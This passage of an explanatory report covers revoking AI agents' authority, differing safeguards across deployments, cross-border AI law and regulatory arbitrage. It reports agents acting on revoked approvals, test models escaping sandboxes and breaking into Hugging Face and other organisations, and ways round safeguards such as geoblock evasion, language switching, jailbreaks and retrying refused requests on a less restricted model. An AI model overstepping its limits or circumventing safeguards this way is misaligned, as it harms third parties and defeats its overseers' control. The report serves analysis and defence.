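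Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect. If an order times out just before a revocation, the revocation prevents a retry, but the company still doesn't know whether the supplier received the first attempt. Zhou and Zhang recommend querying the service that handled the request. Until it responds, the company should treat the laptops as possibly bought and keep that part of the budget reserved.

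Delegation also raises the question of which agents should lose their authority. Suppose a purchasing agent and a maintenance agent have both authorised the same price-comparison agent. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, the price-comparison agent should still be able to work for maintenance. In *VERA*, an agent loses its authority only if every chain of delegation leading to it passes through the withdrawn link.

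Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed test workflows and withdrew individual delegations. One rule revoked every agent further down the chain, and it cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent still had valid authority from another source. Another rule followed the chain only within one operator's systems, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where some of the agents that should have lost authority belonged to another operator. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the counts show how each rule handles a given structure, not how common such structures are.

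Withdrawing several delegations at once can also go wrong. If the company withdraws both the purchasing and the maintenance delegation, software that checks them one at a time sees that the other one still supports the price-comparison agent, so it revokes nothing. In randomly generated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases. The software has to remove all the withdrawn links first and then work out which agents still have a valid chain.

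### Information an agent already has

Revoking access to data prevents further reading, but it does not erase what the agent has already read. In an example from *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents in its context after losing its credentials. The operator can end that session and delete the agent's stored data. But if the agent has emailed the records to a supplier, the operator can only ask the supplier to delete them.

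An agent may also remember an approval that no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks in which their authorisation could change before they acted. The instructions stated the authorisation rule, but without a notice of the change, all five usually completed the tasks and caused unauthorised effects, even when they could have looked up the current status. A timely notice prevented nearly all such effects with the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Telling an agent about a revocation therefore helps, but it still leaves the decision to the model.

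Long-term memory can bring back a revoked rule much later. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store information for agents between sessions. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. None handled the revocation correctly in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had ended. Two marked it as revoked but still returned it, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both ranked it above its replacement.

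With those two systems, agents running on nine models broke the current policy in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The agents saw both policies but not the mark showing which one was out of date. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to a million dollars, but the agent's instructions explicitly prohibited the transfer, and agents made it in only 3.9% of trials. An enforcement point with the current limit would have stopped these transfers too, but many of an agent's decisions, such as what advice to give an employee, never pass through one. When Shen and colleagues had the memory system withhold revoked records from the agents, the agents took no forbidden action in any of the 1,620 trials.

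## Where do safeguards differ between deployments of the same AI system?

Safeguards can still differ between deployments of the same AI system after every policy update has arrived. In 2026, an AI product's behavior could depend on which button the user pressed, the user's country, the interface that carried the request and the kind of customer who sent it.

### Grok's image editor in January 2026

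Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. In early January 2026, governments protested that people were using it to undress women and children in photos. A prompt such as "remove her clothes" was enough (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The nonprofit AI Forensics had analysed over 20,000 images made with Grok and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire". Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January.

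Late on 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on X, which people address in posts, would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user. X also introduced a geoblock that stopped the Grok account and "Grok in X" from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only for users in places where such images are illegal. xAI also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers so that it could hold abusers accountable.

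*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still open the image editor through an "Edit image" button on X and in Grok's separate app and website. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis.

X's geoblock deliberately makes safeguards differ by country, because the laws differ. A user can get around it by appearing to be in another country, for example by sending the request through a server there. That is a small obstacle for an agent whose operator already rents servers in several countries. X also has to update the filter as laws change. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, for instance, began to apply in December 2026.

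The "Edit image" button suggests that safeguards also differ by product surface, meaning the button, app or page through which a request reaches the system. A user can exploit this difference without leaving the country or even the website. Part of the difference was visible in the announcement, which mentioned the Grok account and Grok in X but not the separate app or website. Differences by country and by product surface need separate fixes. Updating the list of countries doesn't extend the filter to a button it misses, and adding the filter to every button still leaves users in some countries with more permissions than users in others.

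Kurtenbach's Associated Press report does not say whether the bikini images showed real people, so they may not have broken the new rule. The AP also ran its check only hours after the announcement, so some products may not have received the change yet, and the gap may have been temporary. Repeating the check a week later, with the same photo in every product and in several countries, would have shown whether the gap was a rollout delay or a lasting difference.

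### One injury reported through three interfaces

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour varies with the interface. They wrote a message of about 120 words in the voice of a distressed person who had quarrelled with someone over a bottle of perfume, been pushed and fallen down the stairs. The message mentioned a bump on the head but not how serious it was.

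The researchers sent this message to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok by three routes: the voice version of each company's consumer product, the text version, and the programming interface (API) that developers use to build a model into their own products. Consumer products usually add their own instructions to the model, but the researchers added none when they used the API. They collected 30 answers per model and route, 360 in total, and coded each for five protective behaviours. The table shows how many of each set of 30 answers asked about the user's safety or condition, and how many told the user to get medical care.

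| Model | Asks about safety: API | Voice | Text | Urges medical care: API | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 22 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 0 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 0 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 0 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

When accessed through the API, none of the four models asked about the user's safety, although each did in at least one consumer product. A model that asks in about 10% of its answers could, by chance, never ask in a sample of only 30. Chance could therefore explain Grok's result, but not Claude's drop from asking in 22 or 23 answers to asking in none.

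Some of the difference may come from the models, since Gemini, GPT and Grok each ran different models in the API and the consumer product. Gemini's API answers, for example, came from 3.1 Flash-Lite and its consumer answers from 3.5 Flash. Eight of GPT's 30 API answers also stopped at a length limit, which could have cut off a closing question. GPT's consumer answers came from a version of ChatGPT designed for work tasks, which may respond differently from the ordinary chat.

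Claude is the cleanest comparison because Lee and colleagues list Sonnet 5 for all three routes. Its API does not accept audio, so the model received a transcript and measurements of the speaker's voice. Its API answers were the longest of the three, with a median of 276 words against 217 in the text product, so a lack of space does not explain the missing question.

Which route protects the user best depends on the behaviour. The API came last for questions about safety, but every API answer urged medical care, which the voice products often failed to do. Claude advised keeping away from the other person in 22 API answers and only 3 text answers. The other three models gave this advice more often in text answers than in API answers, and Gemini gave it in 26 text answers and no API answers. A higher count is not always better, because advice to break off contact can be presumptuous when the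 model knows nothing about the relationship, as Lee and colleagues point out.

A company that builds a helpline on the API therefore cannot assume it will behave like the consumer product. The company has to write its own instructions and test the result, particularly if it buys access through a reseller, since some resellers serve a different model from the one they name. The experiment tested how models treat a person who needs help, and does not show that an agent could exploit these differences. When a model leaves out a question about safety, that does not allow an agent to take any action that another access route would have blocked.

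### Voting questions and Claude's developer interface

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections concerned the same kind of difference. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. Its founder reported the October results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Wrong or outdated facts appeared in one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

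According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test by saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Claude learns from a fixed set of data, and Anthropic says Claude can find current election information when web search is enabled, so a developer who calls the model without web search may get last year's election deadline. An older Anthropic page on election misuse lists changes to prompts on claude.ai and audits of what customers do with the API. Changing a prompt can improve an answer before the user sees it, while an audit mostly finds problems afterwards.

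But if Claude made as many mistakes on the web interface, inactive safeguards cannot explain much of its error rate. To settle this, someone would have to ask the same questions on both interfaces on the same day, with web search on and off, and publish the error rate for each. Whatever the result, voters can also use Claude through other companies' apps, which run on the developer interface and have only the protections those companies switch on.

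The test results also differed by language. For the same voting questions, 32% of the answers in Spanish were refusals, errors or blank, compared with 14% in English. Gardner does not separate refusals from technical failures, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from safeguards. Where safeguards do vary by language, an agent could, with almost no effort, translate its request to look for a language with more permissive safeguards.

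### Why Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards

Some safeguards differ between deployments for good reasons. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model, in the same words, to find a flaw in the same software. Helping everyone would help the criminal, but refusing everyone may leave the hospital's flaw unfixed. A company can avoid this choice by considering who is asking as well as what they ask for.

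Differing safeguards are the reason for the split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone, while applications for Mythos go through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

The safeguards also affect people whose work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous versions, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in unrelated tasks. With the earlier Fable 5, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) passed the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users complained that Fable had become less intelligent.

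Such a handover can also create a risk, because an agent that triggers the safeguard by accident may continue its work on a model that is easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. If only a handful of attacks succeeded, however, this would be weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

The two-tier arrangement works only if Fable's safeguards withstand attempts to get past them. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls after the discovery of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That rate would stop most people who try only a few times,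 but if 1% of attempts got through independently, an agent making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and the provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier. The block rate is therefore a poor measure of protection against a persistent agent unless the provider also counts refusals, preferably across accounts.

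The arrangement also depends on who can reach Mythos. Grok's "Edit image" button was open to any user, but an agent needs an approved organisation's credentials to call Mythos. But if an approved company gives one agent credentials for both products, the agent can send Mythos any request that Fable refuses, and software that retries failed requests might do so automatically. The company can prevent this by giving Mythos credentials only to the agents that do the approved work.

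Finally, restricting a model achieves little against attackers who can get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with a rate *λ* at which each group finds a substitute. The probability that a member of the group has one after *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

Commey's baseline example sets *λ* at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, because attackers may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model to everyone at the outset would have given all of them access, so the restriction would still be holding back a larger share of defenders (50%) than of the attackers it is aimed at (39%).

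This does not yet justify releasing the model. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get one, so a general release would help them most, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The rates are also illustrative, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how long each group needs to find a substitute. As some evidence of how soon substitutes appear, Commey cites UK AISI's July 2026 estimate that the leading downloadable models perform about as well at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding Mythos may therefore delay a well-equipped attacker by months. A verification programme reduces the harm that withholding the model does to defenders, but only for those who have already been approved.

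### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 involved one deployment with reduced safeguards and others whose safeguards hindered the defenders. An AI agent broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

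Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had come from one of its internal tests. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To find out the most that the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products. During the test, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers. According to Commey, OpenAI's later investigation identified an internal research model as the main driver.

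OpenAI's public safeguards did not apply to the agent, so they could not protect Hugging Face. The reduced safeguards had seemed acceptable because the tests were supposed to run in isolation, which meant that protection depended on that isolation. OpenAI has since announced stronger protections and monitoring for its internal tests. OpenAI's staff had placed the agent in a weakly guarded deployment, so the incident is not an example of an agent seeking one out.

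Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked them. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

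The team's switch looks much like the purchasing agent's after region A refused its laptop order, but the team's was legitimate. A rule that blocked every request that had been refused elsewhere would have slowed the defence. A check therefore needs to account for who is making a request and why, which the hosted models could not determine from the attack records alone.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Commey adds that the case does not show that releasing more models would have prevented the intrusion, and that nobody has measured how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work or how long it takes to get an exception. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. The intruder had spread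 through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, so an application filed after the attack began might have been approved too late to help.

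## To whom do national AI laws apply when an agent works across borders?

An agent's work can fall under several countries' laws or none, because the company that built it, the person using it, the computer it runs on and the computer it acts on may all be in different countries. It can also be unclear whether a law covers internal testing. The agent that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

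### Four tests of territorial scope

Suppose a company in country X builds a purchasing agent and runs it on servers there. A user in country Y asks for laptops, and the agent places the order on a supplier's server in country Z. Lawmakers can make a law's application depend on where the provider is based, where the user is, where the system runs, or where its output is received or its effect occurs. The table shows which countries' laws would apply to the agent under each of these tests if all three countries used the same one.

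| Test | Law of X (provider and agent) | Law of Y (user) | Law of Z (supplier's server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the provider is based | applies | does not apply | does not apply |
| Where the user is | does not apply | applies | does not apply |
| Where the system runs | applies | does not apply | does not apply |
| Where the output or effect lands | does not apply | may apply | applies |

The last test may also catch the agent in Y, because the user there pays for the laptops.

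Countries with identical safety rules can still leave a gap if they use different tests for when those rules apply. Suppose an agent places an order for a user in country Y, the agent's provider is based in country Z, and the system runs in country X. If X's law applies only when the user is in X, Y's only when the provider is based in Y, and Z's only when the system runs in Z, none of the three laws applies to the order. All three would apply if X looked at where the system runs, Y at where the user is, and Z at where the provider is based.

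A legal test based on where the agent runs is easy to escape, because the provider can move the agent to a data centre in another country without the user noticing. Escaping a test based on where the company is located takes much longer, because the company itself has to move. A test based on where the agent's actions take effect is the hardest to escape, since a purchasing agent has to place its order somewhere. It is also the hardest to plan for, because the agent may find a cheaper supplier in another country partway through a task and become subject to a law the provider has not reviewed.

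### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* combines several tests. The Act mainly applies to:

- providers that put an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based
- deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use an AI system, if they are in the EU
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if the output of their system is used in the EU

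If country Y is in the EU, the Act covers a company there that uses the purchasing agent. It also covers a provider that offers the agent on the EU market.

If only Z is in the EU, whether the Act applies depends on the output test. The Act counts decisions that can influence "virtual environments" as outputs, so an order on a French supplier's server could qualify. However, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, that refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". If the user asked for the cheapest laptops anywhere in the world and the agent chose a French supplier, it is unclear whether anyone intended the output to be used in the EU.

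A provider is not covered by the EU AI Act merely because it is based in the EU or has servers there, so one that sells its agent only outside the EU could be exempt.

Even when the Act applies, it may require little. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most duties concerning AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as certain systems used in education or the courts. An agent that orders office supplies probably isn't high-risk, and the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. The paper also argues that the Act rests on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between human roles. These assumptions fit poorly with an agent that chooses its own tools, helpers and suppliers during a task.

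The Act is also hard to enforce against foreign companies. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and a lawyer quoted by The Next Web notes that the EU can fine a company just for refusing an information request. Yet the EU had to ask Anthropic for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews (2026) that the US government could also treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

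### Illinois and South Korea use different tests

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of face scans, fingerprints and similar data, including by AI systems. It does not define its territorial reach, so Illinois courts ask whether the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google argued that the law did not apply because its conduct had occurred in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

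The court's refusal to dismiss the case suggests that moving a server is not enough by itself to avoid the law under this test, although the refusal is not a final ruling. The result could differ if an agent working for a user outside Illinois collected photos of Illinois residents from a website also hosted outside the state. Fewer of the events would have taken place in Illinois, even though the same people's faces were scanned.

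South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses an effects test. Its Article 4 extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This test could cover conduct that the EU's output test does not. If an agent in Singapore bought up a scarce component worldwide and Korean manufacturers had to pay more as a result, the agent would have affected the Korean market even if nobody in Korea used its output.

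Such a broad test makes it hard for a foreign provider to know when the law applies. The law's duties are also only partly defined. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) explains that the Korean law requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, but leaves much of the detail to secondary rules and guidelines.

### Does the research exemption cover an agent that escapes?

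The EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". These exemptions became controversial after several tests went wrong in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, a Claude model reached the internet during an Anthropic test and attacked three organisations. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

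The argument for exempting these incidents is that they happened during testing, which the Act does not regulate. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who was interviewed for the piece, describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market. An internal research model has not been placed on the market, even if it breaks into someone else's computer.

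The European Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Commission's guidance also requires providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

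The exception for real-world testing may help the Commission less than it seems. The Act defines such testing as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Hugging Face's servers were real, but OpenAI had planned an isolated test. A court would have to decide whether the plan or the result matters more.

The AI Act's exemption for work before release is weaker for a model already on sale in the EU. The hardest case is a model that a company uses only internally, such as the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. If they do not, a company could avoid the Act's duties for a powerful model by keeping it in-house. Academics who publish their models on platforms such as GitHub may have to comply, according to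 *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025).

The Commission has not yet opened formal investigations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents, but that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, considered them insufficient and formally requested information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the Commission would examine both the break-ins and how the companies had prepared for such an escape. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

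Even if the exemption holds, the Act still requires the companies to follow other applicable EU law in their tests. Laws against hacking apply whether or not a model is for sale.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Act prohibits some AI practices outright. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that undress people, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, videos and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

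A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. These safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, so a provider that relies on a geoblock would probably have to consider EU users who get around it.

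The ban is narrower than one might expect from the protests over Grok in January. Its recitals exclude realistic images of partly nude people that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover most bikini pictures, although they may break other laws.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Suppose a company tells an agent to make an advert featuring a celebrity more eye-catching, and the agent produces a nude image that nobody asked for. The company probably hasn't broken the ban by using the agent. Whether the agent's provider has broken it would depend on how foreseeable the image was and what safeguards the provider had.

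### How a company could follow the wording and defeat the purpose

Yew and colleagues examine how companies might reduce their duties under the AI Act without breaking it. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. An avoision strategy complies with the law's wording, goes against its intent and saves the company something. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

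The taxonomy sorts strategies by the part of the Act they target and supports each with an older example from another field.

| Target | Possible strategy under the AI Act | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Have a person outside the EU turn the AI's output into a decision for EU customers | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals when the EU regulated genetic modification |
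| Exemptions | Organise commercial work as research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
| Categories | Present a system for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck |

If a person abroad makes the decision using AI advice, the company could argue that only a human decision, not an AI output, reached the EU. That decision might be just as risky as an AI output, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. A court could also reject the argument, since the stated aim of the recital about intended use is to prevent circumvention.

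Yew and colleagues also suggest that deployers might move their servers out of the EU. As the Act is worded, this would help an EU-based deployer little, because the Act applies based on where the deployer is, not where its servers are. Training models abroad might work better. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

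The taxonomy assumes that companies compare costs and look for the cheapest lawful option. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing this under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. Their paper therefore lists openings that companies could use, but contains little information about how often they will use them.

It also describes companies, not agents. A company needs lawyers and managers to plan such a strategy, but an agent could take some of the same steps while carrying out a task. It could pay a freelancer abroad to pass on a result, run part of its work on a server in another country or describe a purchase differently. It could do so without knowing about the AI Act. But it cannot change where its provider or user is based. If a law's reach depends on those locations, the agent's choices of server and supplier don't affect whether that law applies.

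### Regulation as a game between governments and companies

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include the government's response. They model regulation within one country as a game in which the players move in turn:

1. The government decides whether to regulate AI.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
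4. Companies can leave the market altogether.

The game can end with no regulation, compliance, some companies complying while others evade, or companies withdrawing. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear that evasion will lead to tougher rules.

Suppose compliance with a country's AI law costs a company 400,000 euros, while evasion costs nothing unless the regulator imposes a fine of 15 million euros. A company that cares only about money would evade the law if it thought the chance of a fine was below about 2.7%. Broadening the law's scope to cover conduct abroad can raise that chance, but it may also lead the company to withdraw from the country if compliance costs more than it earns there.

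Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four ways national rules could interact. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may harmonise them. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide. Or the rules may diverge so far that companies need separate products for each country. The researchers expect countries to insist on their own rules where they see vital interests, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They consider global harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term.

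In the model, governments and companies act strategically, and companies may persuade regulators to serve business interests. It offers a way to think about the options but does not estimate how often each outcome will occur. In this model too, companies choose whether to evade. A company that uses an agent might decide to comply and still benefit from evasion, because its agent tried another country after a refusal. The threat of a larger fine helps in that case only if the company can detect and prevent this behavior.

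### Reasons for laws to differ

Different laws can reflect different values. One country may care more about privacy and another about cheap access to new services, and there may be no neutral way to decide between them. Lancieri and colleagues think varied national rules can work well if complying with each is fairly cheap and companies do not depend heavily on economies of scale.

Governments can also learn from differences between national rules. If countries try different rules for agents' payments, for instance, they can compare fraud losses and delays, which they couldn't do under a single worldwide rule. But *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act itself as a space for constant experimentation and argues that this makes the rules less stable.

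A mistake in a single shared rule would also affect every country that adopted it. The EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026 after late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Countries that had not copied the Act did not have to undo the same timetable. Having separate regulators also limits the damage if companies gain too much influence over one of them. Lancieri and colleagues say companies gained such influence over Ireland's privacy regulator, and warn that they could push harmonised rules in their own favour too.

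*When AI Rules Diverge* notes that where AI laws differ between countries, large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones may have to leave some markets or accept legal risks. One remedy it proposes is mutual recognition, under which a country accepts compliance with another country's law as sufficient. This would save companies work, but if some recognised laws are stricter than others, companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

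Each of these arguments for differing laws is weaker if agents can easily switch countries. A strict payment rule does little to uphold a country's values if agents can serve its residents under a neighbour's law. A fall in fraud under that rule would not show that it works either, because the fraudulent payments might have moved to the neighbouring country. The benefits of differing laws therefore depend partly on deciding which law applies by tests whose result an agent cannot change by choosing another server.

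## Do regulated firms move to the most lenient regulator?

Firms could choose between regulators long before AI agents could, and economists have measured their choices. Banks and manufacturers do shift activity towards more lenient places. But many firms stay put, and those that move usually do so for other benefits as well.

### When a move pays

Suppose a firm wants to do something that could bring a penalty of 100. In venue A, the chance of a penalty is 20%, so the firm expects to lose 20 on average. In venue B, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is 5. Moving from A to B saves 15, so a firm that cares only about money will move if that costs less than 15. In general, it moves if

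(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *F* > *c*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a penalty in the old and the new venue, *F* is the size of the penalty and *c* is the cost of moving.

This formula does not include the wording of the rules. The chance of a penalty depends on what a rule forbids and how often it is enforced, so that chance can differ between two venues with the same rule.

An expensive move can be worthwhile because the firm pays for it once and then saves on every action in the new venue. If moving costs 1,000 and each action saves 15, the firm recovers the cost after 67 actions. That would take 67 years for a firm that acts once a year, but about seven seconds for an agent that places ten orders a second.

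The firm can also obey the rule. If compliance costs 8 per action, moving to B for a single action is cheaper only if the move costs less than 3, because the firm still expects to lose 5 in B. Cheaper compliance can therefore keep firms in place even if neither venue changes its enforcement.

The formula assumes that the firm knows both probabilities and that the venues are otherwise equally good. Neither is usually true, which explains much of what economists have found.

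### Same rules, different examiners

State-chartered banks in the United States have two regulators, a state banking department and a federal agency. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting most of the smaller ones every 12 or 18 months. After each inspection, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). A bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums.

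Simply comparing banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, because weak banks may seek out the lenient ones. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by using the rotation. Because the schedule determines who inspects a bank, they could compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

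Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Agarwal and colleagues say federal regulators downgraded almost twice as often, but the ratio is closer to 1.6 for all downgrades and exceeds 2 only for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners also issued 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal exam and partly recover after a state exam.

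Both groups applied the same rules, so a seam can come from differences in enforcement alone. In the purchasing example, every region could require a manager's approval for orders above 1,000 euros. If managers in region B approved almost everything within seconds while those in region A questioned half the orders, the agent would still do better in B. An operator would have to compare approval rates for similar orders to find this seam, because the written policies would be the same.

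The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to an early version of the study (CSBS, 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate their work whoever leads an inspection, that ratings require judgement, and that the harsher rating is not necessarily correct. Coordination would normally bring the ratings closer together, so it does not explain the gap.

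The point about judgement is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to become "problem banks" later. But a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so this result also depends on the examiners' judgement. Bank failures are a more objective measure, and states with a larger gap between federal and state ratings had more of them. That fits the idea that lenient examiners delayed necessary corrections, although the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect here.

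Later research supports the idea that stricter supervision changes what banks do. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that stricter supervision during the global financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. They used the rotation of examiners to separate the effect of supervision from that of the banks' condition (2026 slides for the paper). Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that banks placed under a new joint European supervisor, above the national ones, had to increase their capital.

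State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. An increase in unemployment of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about 50%. States that spent less of their budget on training examiners were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners are lenient with banks where they hope to work. A difference between regulators can arise unintentionally when one office has less training or stands to lose more from a strict decision.

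### How many banks change supervisor?

The rotation shows that examiners differ, but not whether banks move to more lenient ones, because banks on the rotation do not choose their examiner. The same study has mixed evidence on whether banks move. The number of banks that left the rotation early by switching charters or relocating was "fairly limited", and whether a bank left was unrelated to who was examining it. But states with more lenient examiners attracted significantly more new state-chartered banks, counting both start-ups and banks that relocated.

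Some individual moves fit the model well. The mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide's previous supervisors had been scrutinising its property appraisals and had criticised a risky type of mortgage, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite.

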